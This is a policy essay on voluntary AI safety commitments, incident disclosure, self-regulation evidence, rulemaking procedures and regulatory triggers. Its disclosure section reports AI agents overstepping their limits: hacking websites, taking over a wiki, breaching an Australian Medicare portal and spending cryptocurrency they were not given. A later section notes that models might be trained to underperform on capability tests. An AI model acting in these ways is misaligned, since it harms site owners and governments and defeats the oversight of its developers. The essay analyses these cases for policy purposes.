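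None of this would show up in a compliance score, because a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn. The promise to pause was also the most demanding one in the frameworks, and the companies weakened it as their models approached the levels at which it might have constrained them.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026, and when

The incidents of 2026 tested whether developers would report their own failures, which earlier promises had left vague. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was slow to mention a similar case. In early September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the researchers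 found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade.

OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks. It said it had not disclosed it because the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI promised a disclosure policy. Within the week, outside researchers had traced its agents to more sites, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

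On 16 September, OpenAI published the policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) examined the 19 cases listed on OpenAI's disclosure page a month later. The earliest dated from January and most from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed most of them months late. In one case, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it.

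OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these embarrassing details. But a company can report only what it has noticed. An automated grader checking the hospital-data task did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem, and OpenAI learned of the cryptocurrency payment about three months after it happened.

The case with the best documentation involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages in November, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence:

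- **19 June.** An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team documents the incident, having found it in a review of billions of agent runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
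- **11 September.** Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **19 September.** The news reaches the prime minister's office.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the breach. It knew for at least the last 29 of those days and may not have known before then. The Australian side then added a nine-day delay. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and offered the agency a briefing. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still thought the company had taken too long.

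Yet the delay broke no clear promise, because neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for developers to tell the victim of an incident. A binding rule could have limited the 29 days. It would have done less about the 54 days, unless it also required the developer to monitor its agents closely enough to catch a break-in within days.

Voluntary disclosure also penalises the companies that disclose the most. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection compiled before the summer, contains 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other developers had nothing to report.

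### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists who study older industries can compare companies that made voluntary safety promises with similar companies that didn't. The chemical industry is the best-studied case. Its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years, members reported their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for failing to follow the codes.

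In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic releases to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members. Companies that polluted heavily for their size and line of business were more likely to take part. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

Such a comparison can mislead if the companies that join differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by predicting each plant's membership from the characteristics of its owner's other plants. Using data on more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution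 across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every hundred plants. The programme did much better on accidents, probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution.

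In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. Total releases fell by 50% in 1994, a year early, and the agency declared success. But because the cuts were measured from 1988, the total included reductions that companies had made before the programme began.

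Researchers have disagreed about the programme's effect ever since. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies, allowed for differences between those that joined and those that didn't, and credited the programme with a 28% reduction between 1991 and 1993. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) pointed out that the law required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals, both of which damage the ozone layer, regardless of the programme. Without those two, she found no reduction by participants in several major industries, including chemicals. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) could not attribute the decline to the programme either. Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna (2012) re-examined the data for individual facilities and again found a reduction.

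The 33/50 program probably had a modest effect at best, much smaller than the official total suggested. The dispute is also a reason for caution about the AI scores. Economists had yearly federal data on every large plant, with thousands of non-participants for comparison, and still disagreed after twenty years. Nearly every leading American AI developer signed the 2023 commitments, so there are hardly any non-signers to compare them with.

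### When the threat of a law keeps companies honest

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli model why a company would accept a costly voluntary agreement. The company compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law it might otherwise face, multiplied by the chance that the law passes. The more likely and expensive the law, the more the company will agree to do. The same reasoning applies to keeping a promise after making it.

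Suppose a promised safety programme costs a developer $30 million a year, and a law would cost it another $100 million. Suppose also that the chance of a law is 10% if the industry keeps its promises, but rises to 50% if it breaks them, because legislators lose patience.

- Keeping the promise costs $30 million plus 10% of $100 million, or $40 million on average.
- Breaking it costs 50% of $100 million, or $50 million on average.

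So the developer keeps its promise. If legislators lose interest and the chance of a law after a breach drops to 25%, breaking the promise costs $25 million on average while keeping it still costs $40 million, so the developer stops keeping it. More generally, a company keeps a promise costing *c* when *c* < (*q* − *p*) × *L*, where *L* is the cost of the law, *q* is the chance of the law if companies break their promises, and *p* is the chance if they keep them. The threat of a law also limits what companies will offer in the first place. With *q* at 25% and *p* at 10%, they would not keep a promise that cost more than $15 million.

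The example treats the industry as one company, but real companies can free-ride. Suppose six developers have made a promise and one quietly breaks it. If outsiders can't easily see the breach, the chance of a law might rise only from 10% to 15%. The defector's expected cost is then $15 million instead of $40 million, and each of the other five can make the same calculation. A threat against a whole industry works only if someone can see what each company is doing, or if the companies can punish one another.

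Some evidence supports the model. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership of environmental groups. The record in AI is also consistent with the model. The Future of Life Institute noted that five developers, including xAI, published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The pause pledges weakened after Washington had turned away from safety rules. Anthropic named that political climate among its reasons, but it also named competition, and the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

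Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because they only wanted the threat to go away. Companies with a poor record of compliance were the least likely to follow through. Frequent inspection may therefore make a voluntary scheme more effective than threatening legislation would.

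By this reasoning, the Accord started from a weak position, because the president opposed federal legislation and outsiders cannot see most of the controls. State laws and foreign governments partly make up for the missing threat of federal legislation. For example, Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

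### The case for starting with promises

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of this evidence and still argue that promises are worth having. Their best example is Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have followed Anthropic. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI then made such frameworks part of regulation. Legislators could see what a framework looked like and that large companies could operate under one, which made it harder for lobbyists to call the idea unworkable.

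Promises can also change what happens inside a company. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says its safety policy pushed it to build them. The company has an interest in saying so, but the filters exist, and some competitors have built similar ones.

The problems with thresholds also support the defenders. Anthropic chose its capability levels in good faith in 2023 and discovered by 2026 that its tests could not show whether a model had reached them. A company can rewrite a policy like that in a few months. If Congress had put the same levels into a statute in 2023, developers and regulators might still be arguing in court about what they meant. But the freedom to revise also let xAI delete its thresholds. A government that wants to allow revisions but not deletions like xAI's could at least require companies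 to publish their reasons for each change, as Anthropic did.

Critics reply that promises can delay the laws they are supposed to prepare for. The economic model supports this view, since a company gains from keeping a promise only if doing so makes a law less likely. California and New York passed laws anyway, which suggests the delay is not inevitable, but Congress has not yet done so.

The argument that voluntary promises can be made faster than laws is harder to answer. The six companies signed the Accord within months of the summer's incidents, while Australia's government, which wants a law, expects to introduce one in 2027. Until a law takes effect, a government that refuses voluntary promises may have no alternative to them.

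## Who takes part in the negotiation

The US government can negotiate safety requirements with a few developers in a private meeting, as it did for the review framework, or it can use a procedure that lets outsiders watch, comment or sue. The open procedures are slower, and some work only if an agency already has the legal power to make rules. But they let outsiders find out what the negotiators want and object to it.

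| Procedure | Who may take part | What record exists | Who can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks | Whoever officials invite | Internal notes and emails | Usually nobody, since a voluntary result binds nobody |
| Advisory committee | Members the agency appoints; the public can usually watch | Charter, minutes and committee papers | Critics can sue over the procedure, though the advice binds nobody |
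| Negotiated rulemaking | Normally up to 25 members; others can apply for a seat | Minutes and a committee report | People and companies the final rule harms |
| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | Anyone, in writing | The proposal, the comments and the agency's reasons | People and companies the final rule harms |
| Multi-stakeholder drafting | Depends on the organiser | Often successive public drafts | Depends on the legal status of the text |

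### How the American procedures work

Private talks need no formal procedure. A developer can describe an unreleased model or a weakness in its security without its competitors hearing, and officials can finish in weeks.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice. The agency has to balance the members' points of view, announce meetings and normally open them to the public, though it can close a session on classified material or trade secrets. Agencies can avoid the act fairly easily, because an official who asks six companies for their separate opinions, even in the same room, generally hasn't created a committee.

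Negotiated rulemaking puts a round of bargaining in front of the ordinary process for making a rule. Congress authorised it in 1990, and EPA's *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (1996) reproduces the amended law, under which the process runs like this:

1. The head of the agency decides that negotiation is in the public interest. The factors include whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests and whether a balanced committee could agree within a fixed time.
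2. The agency publishes the subject, the proposed members and a target date, and takes comments for at least 30 days. People whom the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat if they think no proposed member represents them.
3. The committee, which includes at least one agency official, meets under an impartial chair. Consensus means unanimity unless the members agree on another definition.
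4. The committee sends the agency its proposed rule, or the parts it could agree on. Any member can attach a separate statement.
5. The agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments before making it final.

The agency may pay the expenses of members who can't afford to take part, which would matter to a small charity negotiating with Google. Nobody can sue under the act over how the agency set up the committee, but courts review the final rule as strictly as any other. *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, notes that an agency doesn't have to publish a rule merely because a committee proposed it.

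In ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency writes the proposal itself. It can still meet companies privately beforehand, so the published comments may not show who influenced the draft. The White House budget office, which reviews important rules, has tried to limit this problem. Its general counsel, Jay Lefkowitz, told a panel in about 2001 that the office tried to meet any outsider who asked and listed its outside contacts online, according to FindLaw's *Administrative Law & Regulation What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*

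Officials usually choose among these procedures themselves. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2019), in *Choosing How to Regulate*, studied thirty years of federal rules on heavy-duty diesel engines, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made through ordinary rulemaking, negotiation and lawsuits. They object to letting an agency choose because it can pick the procedure that lets it evade limits Congress set. The White House had even more freedom with the review framework, since a voluntary scheme doesn't have to go through rulemaking.

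### Whether negotiated rules are faster and less contested

Congress hoped that negotiated rulemaking would produce rules faster and lead to fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested whether it did either. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, fewer than one in a thousand of the rules they issued. The EPA had completed twelve, more than any other agency, so Coglianese compared those with the EPA's ordinary rules.

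An earlier study looked at four of the EPA's twelve completed negotiated rules and found that they took 2.1 years on average, eleven months less than the agency's ordinary rules. When Coglianese included all twelve, the average was 2.8 years, against 3.0 for ordinary rules. Even that small difference may come from his method, because he counted from the public notice and left out some months of preparation. The EPA also had three unfinished negotiated rules. If it had completed them all at the end of 1996, the average would have been 3.1 years.

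Court records showed challenges to 26% of the rules the EPA issued between 1987 and 1991, and to 35% of its significant rules under the main air and waste laws between 1980 and 1991. Companies and other groups challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules, or 50%. Supporters of negotiation often repeated that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, but Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

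Twelve rules is a small sample. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged by luck about one time in five. So the figures don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits, nor do they support the claim that it prevents them.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to promote the procedure, disputed both results on the panel that FindLaw published. He said that negotiation made rules about a third faster, measured by the time taken to reach the agency's actual goal. The EPA published its standard for cleaner petrol within six months of the committee finishing, early enough for oil companies to start redesigning their refineries, although the final rule came out four years after the committee met. On lawsuits, he argued that companies file quickly to protect their position because the deadlines are short. He said that no court had ever reviewed the substance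 of a rule that kept to the committee's agreement. He added that agencies negotiated their most difficult rules, so these should be compared with equally difficult ones.

Harter is probably right about the petrol rule. But ordinary rules also have waiting periods and short deadlines for lawsuits, so adjusting only the negotiated ones would bias the comparison. Coglianese had also checked whether the negotiated rules were unusually difficult. The EPA classed 33% of the negotiated rules as major, against 29% of the ordinary rules in the comparison of how long rules took, and an agency report described the negotiated rules as "second-tier". Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that none of Harter's criticisms undercut his findings.

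The better argument for negotiation is that participants learn from it. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, cite interviews in which participants in negotiated EPA rules reported learning more, and rated the scientific analysis more highly, than participants in ordinary ones. They also spent nearly twice as much of their available resources. Agencies seem to have decided that negotiation is seldom worth it. Between late 2007 and early 2013, they announced only thirteen negotiations, about 2.4 a year, and statute required eleven of them.

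Schuck and Kochevar conclude that negotiation works best when the affected groups are easy to identify, moderate in number and clearly in conflict. Frontier AI only partly fits this description. A committee of 25 could seat every leading American developer and still have room for smaller developers, banks, hospitals and security researchers. It would be much harder to decide who should represent everyone who might suffer from an engineered disease.

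### How the White House drafted the review framework

The review framework came out of about two months of private talks. On 2 July 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating with AI companies over how they release new models. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to the models in the United States and abroad. An announcement was reportedly possible within a week, but none of the text appeared.

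Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was complete and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Companies such as Meta and Nvidia saw the framework at a staff-level briefing the next day, when the White House already considered it finished. A company briefed that late can ask what the rules mean but probably has little chance to change them.

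Even that briefing on the framework included only a handful of companies, a source told Nolan. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a concern that companies that officials hadn't briefed might not volunteer for the review because they knew too little about it.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Smaller developers and those that release their model weights also objected to this. Some developers of open-weight models feared that customers would come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". Nolan found that even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Others pointed out that being outside the framework could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, and officials could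 have asked these developers about them before finishing the text.

Critics with different politics objected to the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a rival bill, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where others could question it.

The White House had reasonable grounds for keeping the negotiation small, but officials could still have shown the unclassified parts to twenty companies instead of three, or asked the public for written comments over a few weeks. A 60-day deadline left no time for a negotiated rule. In Coglianese's data, these rules took 835 days on average across all federal agencies, and the fastest took 179. The subject also included classified tests, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the companies whose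 models the framework was most likely to cover.

### How the European Union drafted its code of practice

The European Union used a much more open process for its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting to developers, businesses that build on their models, academics, copyright holders, campaign groups and national governments. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first session on 30 September 2024.

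The participants split into four working groups. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups and wrote the text. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants sent written comments on each. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the opening session and more than two months late.

Developers of general-purpose models also had dedicated workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that these workshops gave the largest companies privileged access and helped them weaken the code. A campaigner in a plenary of hundreds had much less opportunity to argue over a sentence than a company in a workshop.

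The defence of the workshops with developers is that developers would have to sign the code and carry it out. The chairs needed to know whether a test was feasible or a definition made sense, which would have been hard to learn from a thousand people at once. The workshops would have caused less suspicion if the chairs had published each company's requests and their own responses.

The public drafts let people outside the negotiation notice changes. Early versions would have required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested while the chairs were still writing. The chairs did not restore the earlier wording, and the members could not learn from the drafts whose arguments had persuaded them. People outside the White House talks had no public drafts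 to compare.

### Whether companies write the rules for themselves

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. In 1996 Judge Richard Posner saw signs of this in negotiated rulemaking. An Education Department official had promised student loan servicers that the department would abide by a negotiated consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. Posner wrote that the promise sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated" (Schuck and Kochevar), and the court held it unenforceable.

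A developer that helps write a rule has an interest in making it match what the developer already does. It may also gain from a rule that costs its rivals more. Suppose a rule requires every developer to run a secure testing facility that costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on this, and may already have such a facility, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend 50%.

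The usual argument for including the people who must carry out the rules is that outsiders don't know enough to write workable ones. Harter gave the example of the rules on pilots' rest periods, which the Federal Aviation Administration had tried to revise for twenty years before settling them by negotiation. He also said that the negotiated rules he had examined were stricter than the alternatives and cheaper to carry out, because the people who had to carry them out had helped design them.

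If the capture argument is right, we would expect negotiated rules to burden groups that weren't in the negotiations. Coglianese gives several examples. The petrol rule made independent tanker-truck companies liable if the fuel they carried fell short of the standard, but it exempted some other carriers. The truckers' association, which had no representative on the committee, sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule. Venezuela and Brazil also won a case at the World Trade Organization because the same rule discriminated against foreign refiners. In a rule on furniture coatings, the negotiators listed certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical-industry trade associations that had no seats went to court over the list. These cases don't prove that the negotiators meant to burden anyone. They may simply have overlooked groups that weren't there to speak up, though the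 burden on those groups is much the same.

If the knowledge argument is right, rules written with companies should contain fewer mistakes. The record is mixed. One oil company showed that two sets of limits in the petrol rule were inconsistent, and the EPA admitted the error, so companies do know useful things. But the company raised the point in a lawsuit after the negotiation was over. In talks on leaks from chemical plants, an EPA official noticed that the industry was overlooking a problem with compressors, which the industry raised only later when it challenged the rule in court. Officials and companies both have reasons to keep information to themselves while bargaining.

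The review framework gives some support to each side. Leaving out open-weight models may help the developers of closed models, who had the earliest say. But the framework would also reportedly limit how far a company's own staff could use a model during the government's review, which the largest developers are very unlikely to have wanted. If the knowledge argument is right, two months of talks with three of the best-informed companies in the world should have produced precise terms. Yet a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined, although both help determine which models are covered.

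In Europe, Meta refused to sign the finished code, saying that it went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This suggests that the companies did not fully capture the process, though they may still have weakened the code.

Schuck and Kochevar think critics exaggerate the danger of capture in negotiated rulemaking, because the public comments and court review that follow the negotiation should catch a rule that goes against the public interest. They also argue that companies influence ordinary rules anyway, and that a formal negotiation at least makes the influence visible. These are good arguments for negotiated rulemaking, but they don't apply to the review framework, which went through neither public comment nor court review.

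A government can also get companies' knowledge without letting them write the text. The EU did this by having independent chairs draft it. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter from campaign groups about climate and other corporate standards, suggests further safeguards that would suit AI. It says companies should have no part in choosing other groups' representatives. It also says the organisers should help participants with less money, and should be able to show how they used each contribution or why they rejected it. This last safeguard would have addressed much of the criticism of the EU workshops.

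Such safeguards do less to change who has power in the talks. A company on a negotiated rulemaking committee can block a consensus, but the agency can then write the rule on its own. European developers knew that the AI Act's duties would apply to them whether or not they signed the code. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had rejected the review framework, the White House could only have offered them easier terms or gone without their models, because the executive order gave it no power to require access.

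## Writing requirements that an outsider can check

Negotiators can agree on a sentence that each of them understands differently, and the difference may come out only when somebody tries to enforce it. Drafters can prevent much of this by giving every requirement five parts:

- **Trigger:** the measurable condition that brings a model or company under the requirement.
- **Required act:** what the developer has to do.
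- **Deadline:** when it has to be done, and how often.
- **Evidence:** the records the developer must keep, and who may see them.
- **Pass criterion:** how an examiner decides whether the developer complied.

A requirement needs a trigger that states when it applies and a deadline for complying. Otherwise, a developer can argue that it covers only other companies' models, or delay indefinitely. A short promise to report safety incidents leaves even more undefined. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, lists what such a duty needs: a definition of a reportable incident, a time limit, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. The duty also depends on the developer being able to see what its model is doing, which is no longer possible once anyone can download the weights.

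### Rewriting a clause of the Accord

In the first layer of the Accord, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities in cybersecurity and other areas during training and deployment. A company could arguably keep that promise by having one engineer run one test a year. The steps below illustrate how to turn the cybersecurity part into a requirement that an outsider can check. Nobody has proposed this text, and the numbers are invented.

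1. **Trigger.** "Its models" could include a small program that sorts email. The drafter limits the clause to models that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations across all stages of training.
2. **Required act.** "Monitor" becomes "run a named set of 200 hacking tasks", with the model's safeguards off and with the best tools the developer's own researchers use. Otherwise a developer could get a reassuring score by testing a hobbled version.
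3. **Deadline.** The developer must run the tasks before the model first gets internet access or a user outside the testing team, then every 90 days while anyone uses it. This covers models that a company keeps for its own staff.
4. **Evidence.** The developer keeps the exact model version, the settings and the complete logs for five years, and hands them to an auditor within ten working days of a request.
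5. **Pass criterion.** The auditor repeats the tasks on the same version. The developer complies if the two scores are within ten percentage points. Two honest runs of 200 tasks can differ by several points through chance, so a much smaller margin would punish bad luck.

The clause now looks like this:

> *This is an illustrative requirement.* A developer shall run the 200 tasks in Annex A on every model trained with more than 10^25 operations across all stages of training. For these tests, it shall switch off the model's safeguards and supply the best tools its own researchers use. It shall run the tasks before the model first has internet access or a user outside the testing team, and every 90 days while anyone uses the model. It shall keep the model version, settings and complete logs for five years, and give them to the auditor within ten working days of a request. The developer complies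 if an auditor who repeats the tasks on the same version obtains a score within ten percentage points of the developer's.

This clause requires a developer to measure honestly, but it doesn't limit what the developer does with a dangerous model. A second clause could, for example, confine any model that completes more than half the tasks to an isolated network. Keeping the two clauses separate makes sense because a developer that tests properly still complies with the first one, even if the result is alarming.

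The new clause covers only 200 tasks, so it is narrower than the Accord's wording, which covers any dangerous cyber skill, including those nobody has thought of. A drafter could keep the broad sentence as a statement of purpose and put the checkable clause beneath it. What the clause covers also depends heavily on who writes Annex A. Khan makes the same point about measures of how much AI speeds up its own development, writing that whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous".

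### Training compute as a trigger

The trigger deserves the most care, because a model that falls outside it escapes every other part of the requirement. American and European laws rely mainly on three kinds, alone or together:

| Trigger | When the developer knows it applies | How to avoid it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Stay just below the line, or shift work to stages the law doesn't count | Better methods produce the same abilities with less compute |
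| Company revenue | After the year's accounts close | Build models without selling much | Growth and inflation bring in more companies |
| Capability test | After at least some training | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly | Models reach the top of the scale |

Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications a computer performs to train a model. Legislators like to base duties on it because a developer can estimate it before training, so the duties can begin before a dangerous model exists, and because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

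California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The laws also differ in what they count. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes by the developer. The preamble to the European act counts all activities meant to improve a model before release, explicitly including the generation of synthetic data (training material that one model writes for another). California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute used to generate it doesn't count.

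A rough calculation shows why the counting rule matters. Engineers estimate the compute of a first training run as six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that some of Anthropic's recent Opus models have about 450 billion such parameters and learned from about 60 tokens for each. That makes 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. If reinforcement learning then added 3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, so a law that counted only the first run would miss this model.

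Anthropic's actual totals seem to have been lower still. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. backslashN reported that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models would stay below the threshold even under California's broad way of counting. Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, and Nesov thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well be above the threshold.

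If so, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer in California and would still have to publish a safety framework. But duties tied to a particular model, such as publishing a report when it is released, would not apply to the smaller ones. Incident reporting would also be limited, because California defines a reportable incident largely by what happens to or through a model above the threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That incident involved OpenAI's models, which were responsible for it, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so his claim about the incident is less certain than his general point about the threshold.

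Since June, Anthropic has recommended a trigger of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the recommendation more credible than a company's advice on its own regulation usually is.

A lower trigger would also become outdated. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is about the gain Nesov guesses recent methods have brought. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Lowering the trigger tenfold would therefore offset a little over two years of this progress. A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it work on a problem for longer, and none of that compute counts toward the trigger.

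Outsiders can't easily check how much compute went into training a model either. Developers normally keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its compute. Anyone relying on public estimates might have assumed that a model was covered when it wasn't. A law with a compute threshold should therefore require developers to track training compute as it accumulates and report it to the regulator, including for models somewhat below the threshold.

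The European act has a useful safeguard that lets the Commission make exceptions to the 10^25 threshold in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it shows that the model's abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can seek an exception, but has to argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

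### Revenue and capability tests

California uses revenue to decide which developers bear the heavier duties. A developer of a model above the compute threshold counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Accountants already audit revenue, and counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the duties by putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

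But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance much better than it measures the danger of its models. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has no revenue. California's definition also creates a delay because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If a start-up's revenue rises from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it doesn't count as large until January 2028, even if it released a very capable model a year earlier.

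Leaving revenue out also has a drawback. Khan describes audits and compulsory tests as a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to enter the frontier tier, and says their effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Regulators should probably use revenue as California does, to scale the duties rather than to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need any.

A capability test measures the danger more directly than compute does. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach for cyber skills, and a model that is very good at hacking would meet such a trigger however little compute it used. The main disadvantage is that nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can run tests at intervals during training, but by the time a test finds a dangerous capability, the model's weights already exist and someone could steal them.

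Developers can also lower a model's score by giving it poor tools, stopping the test early, or training it to refuse the test questions while it keeps the underlying skill. A regulator can reduce this problem by running the tests itself or by having an auditor repeat them, as in the illustration. It is harder to keep tests from going out of date. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, stopped being informative once its models passed most of them. Tests also cover only the dangers their designers expected.

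Because compute and capability thresholds have different weaknesses, a law could cover any model that exceeds either one. The capability threshold would still cover a model trained very efficiently, and the compute threshold would still cover one that its developer tested weakly. More models would fall under the law by mistake, so the first duty should be easy to meet, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests.

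### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI made the wider case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

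Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers take the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually followed, and compute

log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The values of −ln *p* are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. Perplexity is *e*^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the average "loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

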